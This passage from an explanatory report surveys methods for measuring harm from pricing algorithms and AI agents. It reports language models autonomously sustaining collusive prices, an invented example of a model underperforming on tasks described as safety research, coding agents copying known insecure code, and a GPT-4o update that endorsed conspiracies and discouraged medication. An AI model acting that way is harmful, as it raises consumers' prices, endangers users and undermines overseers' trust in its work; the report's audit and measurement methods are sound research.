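High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable. So Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, with a unit cost of 1, the other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the discounted profits of the program that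 made it by 3% to 4% on average. After a small forced cut, both programs then cut further, which wouldn't happen if prices were merely drifting back to normal.

The programs also priced almost competitively when collusion couldn't work. When the discount factor δ was 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid could account for most of that. Programs that kept no record of past prices, and so could not punish anyone, also gained little.

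### How well the simulation fits the fuel evidence

German duopolies where both stations adopted software had higher margins, apparently after a delay, and less undercutting. The simulated market developed in the same direction, but all of its sellers used learning programs, so it doesn't directly predict what happens when only one of two stations uses software.

The time scales in the simulations and the German data are hard to reconcile. With mid-range settings, the simulated programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That would be eight years if a period lasted five minutes, whereas the clear rise in German margins came about a year after both stations had adopted the software. But the simulated programs started raising prices long before they settled, and a vendor could train its software in a simulator before selling it.

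Collusion learned in training may not carry over to new rivals. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) took programs that had learned to collude with one rival and paired them with programs trained separately, and the average profit gain fell from 65% to 14%.

Punishment is also hard to identify in the fuel data, because a fixed rule to match price cuts would look similar. In the simulation, when one firm makes a small cut, its rival undercuts that price, and then both prices climb back in steps. Researchers could look for this more specific pattern in the German price register.

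*Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, objects more broadly that Q-learning reaches collusive prices too slowly to matter to a firm, and only if competitors start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to synchronise their software so closely.

The timing of price changes affects collusion, but how much depends on what price data the programs receive. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated two sellers who changed prices at random times. Collusion stayed strong when each program received its rival's current price, even if the two never changed prices at the same time. It almost disappeared when each received only the rival's average price since its own last change, unless they often changed prices together. German stations' current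 prices are public, so irregular timing probably gives motorists little protection in Germany. The 2026 rule that allows increases only at noon makes stations raise prices at the same moment, which could help software to coordinate, although the simulation didn't test such a rule.

### Higher prices from fast reactions

Software can also raise prices without learning to punish rivals. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the economists Brown and MacKay showed in 2023 that all sellers' prices rise when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology.

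The two-station example from the Melbourne fuel study fits this case. A station that sets its price every morning would charge a margin of 12 cents, and a station whose software responds within minutes would charge 10 cents, simply because that is its most profitable response.

Fast reactions probably don't explain the German results, since prices didn't rise in markets with one adopter. Fast reactions may matter more where sellers differ greatly in speed, such as when a large online shop competes with small ones that change prices by hand.

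### A vendor with many clients

A firm that writes its own pricing software wants to profit from using it, but a vendor wants to profit from selling it. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, works out what kind of software a vendor would design for competing firms. In his model, the software adjusts prices to changes in demand, while firms without it charge the same price whatever the demand. A firm will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it.

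If firms decide independently whether to buy the vendor's software, the vendor gains nothing by raising its clients' average price. A firm without the software could undercut the clients, so it would benefit from higher prices even more than they would, and firms would therefore pay less to adopt. But if firms agree to adopt together, the alternative is a market in which nobody has the software, so the vendor does best by maximising its clients' joint profit, as a cartel manager would.

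The table applies Harrington's formulas to invented numbers. Costs are zero, and each firm sells a − p + 0.5r units, where p is its own price, r is its rivals' average price and a is the strength of demand, which averages 15.

| Share of firms adopting | Average price if firms adopt independently | Adopters' average price if they coordinate | Other firms' price if adopters coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
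| None | 10.0 | – | 10.0 |
| Half | 10.0 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| All | 10.0 | 15.0 | – |

Harrington therefore proposes testing whether adopters' average price rises with the share of firms that adopt. The test needs data from periods of both high and low demand, because the software makes prices respond more strongly to demand as more firms use it. If demand rises to 18 in the example, independent adopters charge 12 when half the firms have the software and 13 when all do. An investigator with data only from periods of high demand would find prices rising with adoption and wrongly infer an agreement. The same caution applies to rents during the recovery of 2014 to 2016.

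Harrington cites the German fuel study as a demonstration of his test, but the study fits the test only loosely. The test can't be used in a duopoly, because coordinated adoption there always means that both firms adopt, so the adoption rate never varies. The fuel data also don't identify vendors. And prices could rise with adoption even if the owners had bought their programs independently, because separate programs could each have learned to collude. Harrington discloses that, after he began the work, he was retained by a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company.

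### Language models as price setters

Language models do not need long training in the market, so one objection to the Q-learning results does not apply to them. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 set prices for two firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. The models were told only to maximise long-run profit, and in runs of 300 periods they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose.

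Lee's own experiment tested what happens when competitors use different models. Four sellers used the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Every period, each model received the last 20 periods' prices, its own sales and profits, and short notes it had written to itself. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 periods per run. The table shows results for eight of the combinations, measured over the last 50 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

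| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

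The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Someone who looked only at profits would have called this market competitive, although buyers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The average gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in unmixed markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. The clearest fall came with one seller of each kind, but after correction for the number of comparisons, that result was only just significant on one test and not significant on Lee's main one. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs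 from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

Punishment doesn't seem to have sustained the high prices, which Lee calls collusion. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price, one of them can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, as long as the others don't react. But after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the period after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. The sellers probably missed chances to earn more, so stronger models might compete harder in the same market. They might also learn to punish undercutting, which would make high prices last longer.

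### From a simulated market to a real one

These experiments show that software can keep prices high without an agreement, but not how often it does. Their designers chose the number of sellers, held demand fixed or nearly fixed, and did not let customers or new competitors respond strategically. The choice of algorithm matters too. Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and cite simulations in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude.

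People also decide whether to use the software and whether to follow it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this with 300 participants who played five pricing games in pairs. One group set prices themselves. Another could hand a whole game to a Q-learning program that had already learned to collude, and a third could get the program's recommendations and override them. The program charged the monopoly price of 4 and responded to a price cut by charging 1. In the two groups with access to the program, 45% to 86% of participants chose to use it, depending on the group and the game.

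| | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Program sets prices | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Program recommends prices | 2.1 | 2.2 |

When both players handed over their pricing to the program, the price stayed at 4. But in many pairs only one player used the program, and participants who received recommendations often overrode them. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the program than in the group without it. An experiment that stopped after one game would have found that full delegation raised prices. The result shows that a program's behaviour against copies of itself can be a poor guide to what happens once people choose how to use it. It doesn't show that real software lowers prices, because pricing managers may have more time to learn than laboratory participants and more to lose from a price war.

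### Regret tests

To find out whether a particular company's software avoids competing, investigators can examine its records. Regret is the extra profit that a different price would have earned on the same data. The simplest version compares actual profit with that of the best single price:

regret = profit from the best fixed price, given rivals' actual prices − actual profit.

A regret test holds rivals' prices fixed, so it detects a seller that passes up profitable price cuts. In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, when both programs charged 1.78, either could have raised its profit for that period by about 10% by charging 1.60, but didn't because the other would have retaliated. A regret test would detect that forgone profit. The altered bids in the Australian battery study follow similar logic.

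A single fixed price is a weak benchmark for software that changes prices through the day. The software might earn more than any fixed price would have without ever undercutting a rival. A stricter test is whether the seller would have earned more by replacing every price of 1.78 with, say, 1.60.

Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed an audit in 2024 that uses the data a pricing algorithm collects itself. Investigators don't need the source code, but they need the company's prices, sales and costs, and some way to work out what it would have sold at other prices. They can learn how customers respond if the software sometimes tries prices at random, but they can't tell from its logs what a low price would have earned if it never tried one.

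High regret doesn't prove collusion. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment would have had high regret simply because they priced badly. An algorithm can also cause harm while its regret is low. In the example of the fast and slow stations, the software's price of 10 cents is the best response to its rival's 12, so its regret is zero. If the software had kept its price at 10, the slow station could have earned 12.5% more by charging 9. A regret test would therefore flag the station without the software and clear the one whose fast reactions had raised both prices.

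### Mapping a pricing policy's responses

Logs contain only the situations that arose, and colluding sellers may rarely need to punish anyone. Eschenbaum and Meylahn instead propose testing what the software would charge in every possible situation. An authority would need a fixed copy of each competitor's pricing policy and permission to run it in a test environment, but not the source code, training data, past prices or estimates of demand.

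Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, middle or high price, and respond only to the last pair of prices. The auditor draws a strategy graph, with an arrow from each of the nine possible pairs to the pair that would follow it. If the sellers compete, all nine arrows may point to low–low. In a typical collusive graph, high–high points to itself, low–low points to high–high, and the other seven pairs point to low–low. A seller that undercuts the high price is therefore punished with a round of low prices before both sellers return to the high price.

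The method looks for such a bottleneck by counting the pairs that lead back to the final prices through the same intermediate pair. In the example, this count is eight under collusion, including the punishment pair itself, and one under competition. The method also counts the arrows that lead directly to the final prices. There are two under collusion and nine under competition.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each. The correlation with the profit gain was +0.67 for the bottleneck and −0.67 for the direct arrows, so either measure alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in the gain. That is enough to decide where to investigate further but not to establish collusion. Neither measure has an agreed threshold, and the graph doesn't show whether the final price is high.

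The method would also miss some harmful policies. It classifies sellers as competitive if they punish a price cut by charging low prices forever. Of the 28 equilibria it classified as competitive in the three-price market, 27 included such a punishment, although learned policies rarely did. The method could also miss simple price matching. If two sellers always match the lower of their last two prices, neither gains much from undercutting and prices can stay high, but no path leads from low prices back to high ones through a punishment, so the method has no bottleneck to find.

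The number of situations also grows very quickly, reaching about 2.6 billion for four sellers with 15 prices each and a record of two periods. Software that keeps learning or chooses prices partly at random doesn't have a single fixed response to record, and the language models in Lee's experiment also based their prices on their own notes. For systems like these, an auditor could copy a seller's current records, lower a rival's price in the copy and run the software many times to see whether it retaliates. This would require far fewer queries but could miss a punishment that only a different price cut would trigger.

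## Designs already applied to AI agents

Unlike pricing software, which chooses one number at a time, an AI agent works towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction, taking a series of actions to edit a dozen files in a program, for example, or drive a passenger across a city. Researchers already study some of these agents with designs similar to those used for pricing software. They compare software projects that adopt coding agents with projects that don't, driverless taxis with human drivers, and an AI model's work on one task with its work on a nearly identical task.

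### Software projects that adopted Cursor

Coding agents suit adoption studies because open-source projects keep a public, dated record of every change to their code. The record often shows when a project started using an agent, and it shows what happened to the code afterwards.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can edit many files and run commands. Cursor users can store instructions for the agent in a configuration file inside the project, and the researchers used the date the first such file appeared as the date of adoption. They found these files in 3,306 GitHub projects and kept the 806 that at least ten users had starred (bookmarked), to exclude toy projects and spam. Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

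The study matched each adopter with up to three projects in the same programming language that had seemed about equally likely to adopt. It estimated that likelihood from each project's age and past activity, including its activity in each of the previous six months. The monthly history matters because a growing project is more likely to try a new tool than a declining one that is equally busy at the time. This matching produced 1,380 comparison projects.

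The researchers then fitted a model to the months in which projects weren't using Cursor, used it to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor, and subtracted that prediction from what the adopter actually did. The model uses no data from after adoption, so it avoids the bias that staggered adoption can cause in the traditional regression.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted and made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes). In the second month, they made only 15% more commits than predicted. After that, neither lines added nor commits were significantly higher than predicted.

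The decline in quality lasted longer. The study measured it with SonarQube, a program that scans code without running it. Averaged over all the months after adoption, SonarQube's warnings about possible faults rose by about 30%, and its complexity score, which estimates how hard the code is to understand, rose by about 41%. The paper's discussion gives the complexity increase as 25%, which doesn't match its results table.

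The biggest threat to these findings is the timing of adoption. Suppose a team installs Cursor to rewrite its program. The team would write far more code than usual for a month or two and then slow down, but the new code's warnings and complexity would remain. The study found this same pattern, so the pattern could have appeared even if Cursor made no difference. Neither the matching nor the check of earlier trends, which the study passed, can rule out a change that begins at the same time as adoption.

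Quality declined more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80% of the commits, and in months when someone changed those files again. He et al. take this as evidence that Cursor was the cause. Heavier use of Cursor would explain both patterns, but so would a bigger rewrite of the code.

It is also unclear whether the code got worse or there was just more of it. In a second analysis, which adjusts for the size of the code and the previous month's warnings, adoption had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. He et al. conclude that Cursor increased warnings mostly by helping people write more code, but their main estimate of 30% already adjusts for the number of lines. The second analysis may give a lower figure because the previous month's warnings already reflect earlier use of Cursor, so it measures only what adoption adds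 in one month.

### Autonomous agents and Java projects

A companion study from January 2026, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu), covers agents that work more independently. It dated adoption from an agent's first pull request to a project, which is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. The study separated 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. The table compares its results with those for Cursor. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

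| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | +36.3%* | +3.1% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6%* | +76.6%* | −6.3% |
| Code warnings | +30.3%* | +17.7%* | +19.0% |
| Complexity | +41.6%* | +34.9%* | +42.9%* |

Complexity rose by a similar amount in all three groups, but the effect on output varied widely. The January study's summary gives increases of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, roughly the averages across its two groups.

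These estimates also have weaknesses. The study included only adopters with at least ten pull requests by agents. This leaves out projects that tried an agent and soon gave up, so it probably overstates the lasting gain in output. The projects that had already used an AI editor were compared with only 73 others, and their complexity was already significantly higher than predicted two months before they adopted an agent. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning.

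The average may also hide differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects whose first AI tool was an agent. Code complexity rose by 53% in projects that had no written instructions for AI tools, and by 27% in projects that had them. Such instructions would be an easy remedy if they caused the difference, but the gap between the two estimates is only about 1.3 times its standard error by a rough calculation, so it could be chance. The researchers also checked for instructions in November 2025, after the agents had arrived. Careful teams may both write instructions and keep their code simple. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

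In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (June 2026), Larsen and Moghaddam followed 74 Java projects that adopted agents and 77 that did not, for six months before and after adoption. They counted flaws in how each program's parts fit together, such as two packages that depend on each other. The number of flaws barely changed (+1.1%) while the amount of code grew by 12.8%, so the 6.7% fall in flaws per thousand lines is not good evidence that agents improve a program's structure.

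Suppose a program has 300 flaws in 100,000 lines, or 3.0 per thousand. If an agent adds 12,800 lines without adding or fixing any flaws, the rate falls to 2.7, but the program's maintainers still have 300 flaws to deal with. Measuring an agent's effect by bugs per line or complaints per message sent can mislead in the same way.

The study is too small to show that agents leave a program's structure unharmed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of flaws runs from -8% to +11%, and an 11% rise would nearly match the growth in code. The tool that counted the flaws also failed on some of the largest projects, so they were left out. If the results hold, they could still be consistent with those for Cursor, since an agent can write convoluted code inside each part of a program without tangling the connections between the parts.

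### Finding the agents

All of these studies can find only agents that leave traces. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a census published in June 2026, searched more than 180 million code repositories for four kinds of trace:

- commits from an account that belongs to the agent;
- a standard phrase in the message attached to a commit;
- a tag that the tool adds to the developer's name;
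- a configuration file for the agent.

Each kind of trace misses much of what coding agents do. The census found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, up to late 2025. Searching for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Searching pull requests, the January study's method, missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed that they used Claude Code. Searching commits found only 37 of the 84,704 projects in which Codex, OpenAI's agent, had opened pull requests, because projects often merge those requests in a way that erases the agent's name.

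Projects whose agent use goes undetected can end up in the comparison group. If 40% of the comparison projects had started using an agent over the same months, with the same effect, a true rise of 30% in warnings would appear as 18%. Larsen and Moghaddam found traces of AI in 8 of their 90 original comparison projects, and estimate that correcting for this would change their estimate from 6.7% to 7.4%. That correction misses the many developers who use chatbots or code completion that leave no trace. The Cursor study therefore compares Cursor with the ordinary practice of 2024 and 2025, which included some AI use.

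The method of detection also affects what kind of work a study includes. Khosravani and Mockus classified the work of Devin, an agent that leaves records in both pull requests and commits. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. New features usually add more code than fixes, so a study that finds agents through pull requests may report more growth and complexity than one that finds the same agents through commits.

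A configuration file doesn't prove that anyone used the agent. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had commits signed by Claude. The rest may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or may have dropped it after a day. The same problem arose with rental buildings, where a subscription to pricing software didn't show how often managers followed its advice.

### From worse code to public harm

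Even a perfect estimate of warnings and complexity would be weak evidence of harm to the public. Some warnings are false alarms, and complex code mainly makes work for the people who maintain it, who are often the ones who chose the agent. Users are harmed only if a fault reaches a released version and then makes the software fail or lets an attacker in. Half of the Cursor projects had no more than three contributors and about 50 stars, so many of them probably have few users.

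More direct measures of faulty code give mixed results. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, another agent, developers reversed 1.4% of its commits and 1.0% of human ones. Khosravani and Mockus also checked which commit had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. For all three agents they examined, that commit came from the agent less often than the agent's share of all commits would predict. People may give the agents easier jobs, so this doesn't show that the agents write safer code. The records also lack many recent commits, so the last recorded change to a file is often not the actual last change.

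Security flaws are closer to public harm, since attackers can use them against people who never chose the agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit. "Vibe-coded" commits, where people leave the coding to the AI, introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits by people alone and 0.15 for joint work. But these groups of commits may involve different kinds of work. If people leave web forms to the agent and write calculations themselves, the agent's code would contain more flaws even if it wrote each kind of code as safely as people do. The scanner also doesn't measure whether anyone will run the flawed code or attack it.

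### Driverless taxis and the human benchmark

Researchers can directly count injuries involving driverless taxis. They have no groups of adopters and non-adopters to follow over time, so they compare the taxis' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo, the largest US operator, publishes its own comparison. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

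| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. The comparison with human drivers is only as reliable as the human benchmark, which Waymo builds from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways, where its cars have driven little, and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most.

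An invented example shows why that last step matters. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A taxi company that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If its taxis have 4 crashes per million miles, they look worse than human drivers against the 2.8 average but better against the 4.8 benchmark.

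The benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the mileage total includes both cars' miles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a taxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the first number would make a fleet that matched the human average look over 70% more dangerous than human drivers.

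Waymo can't adjust its human benchmark for the time of day because its traffic estimates are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if the taxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the benchmark understates how often people would crash in the same conditions. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which is reasonable for judging how the taxis affect safety on today's roads but doesn't show whether they drive better than a sober person in a new car. An insurance study that Waymo cites suggests that the age of the car matters little. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than drivers in general and 86% fewer than drivers of recent models.

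### Reporting, authorship and rare deaths

US rules require Waymo to report any crash with an alleged injury, while many human drivers don't report theirs to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The true share may differ between cities. If no injury crashes went unreported, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%. The airbag figures don't use this adjustment.

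A more obvious objection is that Waymo compiled the figures. It has published the methods in academic journals and lets anyone download the data, but it has a business to promote. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, did their own study covering 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They compared the crashes that met this test with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

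The researchers found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 140 crashes as too minor to report.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash. The IIHS study also compares Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, which probably includes suburbs that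 are easier to drive in than the city centre, while Waymo adjusts for neighbourhood.

The IIHS study isn't fully independent, because it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the operators. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to test how much those descriptions leave out across all operators' reports. The model classified 17.9% of crashes with a deployed airbag as too minor to report to the police, because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag, which was recorded in a separate field on the form. In 26 crashes, the form showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the description in only 7. Teoh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment.

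In Jang's data, 52% of driverless taxi crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The rate was 44% for driverless cars carrying passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars reduce injuries, but that isn't evidence of better driving. Airbag deployments help check whether the driving is better, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

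Empty trips also mean that a lower crash rate per mile may not reduce crashes per journey, since a taxi may drive several miles to collect a passenger who would otherwise have taken their own car. At Waymo's current crash rates, though, its taxis would have to drive more than five times the distance they replace before injury crashes increased.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, so it combines them with serious-injury crashes. The combined category contains only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Three more would double Waymo's total and still leave its rate about 90% lower than the human rate. But this result doesn't show whether Waymo reduces deaths, because a system could prevent most serious injuries and still cause a rare kind of fatal crash that human drivers avoid.

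These rates apply only to Waymo, the one operator that publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. A company with a bad record would have little reason to publish its mileage. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. For example, single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars from all operators than for human drivers. But this method can't show whether a fleet crashes more often overall, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

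### Matched tasks for AI models

Researchers can measure how an AI model responds to one feature of a task by comparing its behavior on two versions that differ only in that feature. As with the matched Instacart shoppers, the effects of anything the two versions share, such as the task's difficulty, cancel out.

In an invented example, researchers give a model the same coding tasks under two descriptions. It completes 20% of them when they are described as safety research and 30% when described as work on a commercial product.

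Because the tasks are the same, the gap can't come from safety research being harder in general. The safety description might still be less clear than the other one. That explanation would be less likely if an earlier model scored 30% under both descriptions, because the wording would have to confuse only the newer model.

The test wouldn't show why the newer model did worse under one description. Its training might have led it to avoid work that sounds risky, or to give only rough answers to anything that sounds like research.

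As with matched shoppers, this comparison misses problems that affect both sides equally, so a model that did poor work under both descriptions would show no gap. A 10-point gap on chosen tasks also doesn't show how often the model underperforms in ordinary use, where requests vary more.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave coding agents the same kind of work in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. Insecure existing code made the agents' own code less secure, with average gaps of 7.8% in one set of tasks and 35.4% in another. Adoption studies can't isolate this effect because real projects with insecure code may also have careless staff.

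The agents recognised the existing flaw in at least 64% of cases when asked about it, but copied the pattern anyway. They often cited the existing code's style as a reason. A general reminder about security reduced the effect but didn't remove it. An agent's average effect on security may therefore depend heavily on which projects adopt it, and a result from well-kept projects may not apply to neglected ones.

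### Who bears the harm

Of the three designs, only the taxi comparison directly counts harm to people who neither sell nor use the service. Human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians, and Waymo's cars were in 7. For cyclists the figures are 65 and 9. But if a taxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the comparison leaves the crash out, because police records of human crashes don't include vehicles that nobody hit.

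The coding studies measure conditions that may later harm outsiders. A security flaw matters more to the public than a complexity score, but neither shows that anyone lost money or data. To establish harm, researchers would have to trace a flaw from the commit to a released program and then to an attack or failure.

Matched tasks give the clearest evidence of what changed the agent's behaviour, but they measure public harm less directly. The experiment with insecure code, for example, measured flaws in code that agents wrote for a test, not in software that the public uses.

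## Where the methods fail for AI agents, and what records would help

Researchers were able to study coding agents because software projects keep dated records, and driverless taxis because Waymo publishes its mileage. Outsiders have no comparable records for most AI agents. A company may give a shopping agent to all its customers on one day, replace the underlying model a month later without telling anyone, and never learn what happened to the people affected. Each of these violates an assumption behind the study designs that worked for fuel, rents and rides. Better records and rules could fix some of these problems, but with some loss of privacy, security or speed.

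### Release to everyone at once

Difference-in-differences requires a comparison group of people or places that don't have the system yet. If a company releases an agent to all its customers on the same day, no such group exists, and researchers can only compare outcomes before and after, as they did when Uber moved its UK drivers to dynamic pricing. They could compare heavy users with light ones, but people choose how much to use an agent, so selection could bias the result.

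A staged release solves this problem if the order is random. Suppose a company plans to offer a benefits-advice agent in 40 towns. It randomly picks 20 towns to get the agent in March and adds the other 20 in June. Until June, the second group shows what would have happened in the first without the agent. Wilder and Zhou recommend randomising whole groups, such as schools or hospitals, when it's hard to limit a system to some of the people in them. They also want researchers to register their outcomes and methods before collecting data, so that nobody can search afterwards for an outcome that happened to change.

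The study can find only harms that appear in the gap between the two releases, so a harm that takes a year to develop will not show up by June. A longer gap would reveal more but would delay any benefit to the later towns. Even a few weeks' delay would be hard to justify for a security fix, because attackers could compare the two versions to find the flaw. A rule requiring staged releases would therefore need to exempt urgent fixes.

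### How many people a comparison needs

Random assignment doesn't help much if the groups are too small. Before a trial starts, researchers should calculate how large an effect it could reliably detect. For a rare harm that affects a share p₁ of people without the agent and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a harm normally affects 1 person in 100,000 and the agent doubles it. Then

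n = 7.84 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million.

Researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. If the agent raises the harm by only 10%, each group needs about 165 million people, so the study would need nearly the entire U.S. population.

| Harm without the agent | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 1.6 million |
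| 1 in 10,000 | 240,000 | 16 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 165 million |

In a trial with 100,000 people per group, we would expect one case of the rarest harm in the group without the agent and two in the group with it. Readers would learn almost nothing about that harm from a report of no significant effect.

The study needs more people if many in the first group never use the agent. If only a tenth of them use it and it doubles their risk, harm in the whole group rises by 10%, so the study needs 165 million people per group instead of 2.4 million. The company could avoid this by drawing lots only among people who have asked for the agent, since both groups would then consist of likely users.

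Randomising cities also takes more people than randomising individuals, because cities differ in ways that affect everyone who lives there. If the rate of harm varies between cities with a standard deviation of half the average, then by a rough calculation, detecting a doubling would take about 12 cities of a million people in each group, five times as many people as before.

### Updates without an announcement

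A study of adoption treats the system as one thing that starts on one date, but the model behind an agent can change while its name stays the same. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that OpenAI quietly made to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in the third week of April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had reversed the update by 29 April. A comparison of ChatGPT users with non-users over the whole year would have averaged about one week with the update and 51 weeks without it.

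The sample-size formula shows how much information this loses. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 100,000 people a year and a faulty update doubles its rate for one week. The annual total rises by about 2%, and detecting that would take more than 4 billion people per group. If a dated version log told researchers which week to examine, they would need about 120 million per group, which is still a huge study but about 35 times smaller.

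A log of software releases may not be enough. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about a fortnight apart. The firm's code repository recorded three releases that changed how the agent behaved. But the largest jump in quality, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the previous release. Allowing for jumps at the three releases hardly changed the estimated rate of drift.

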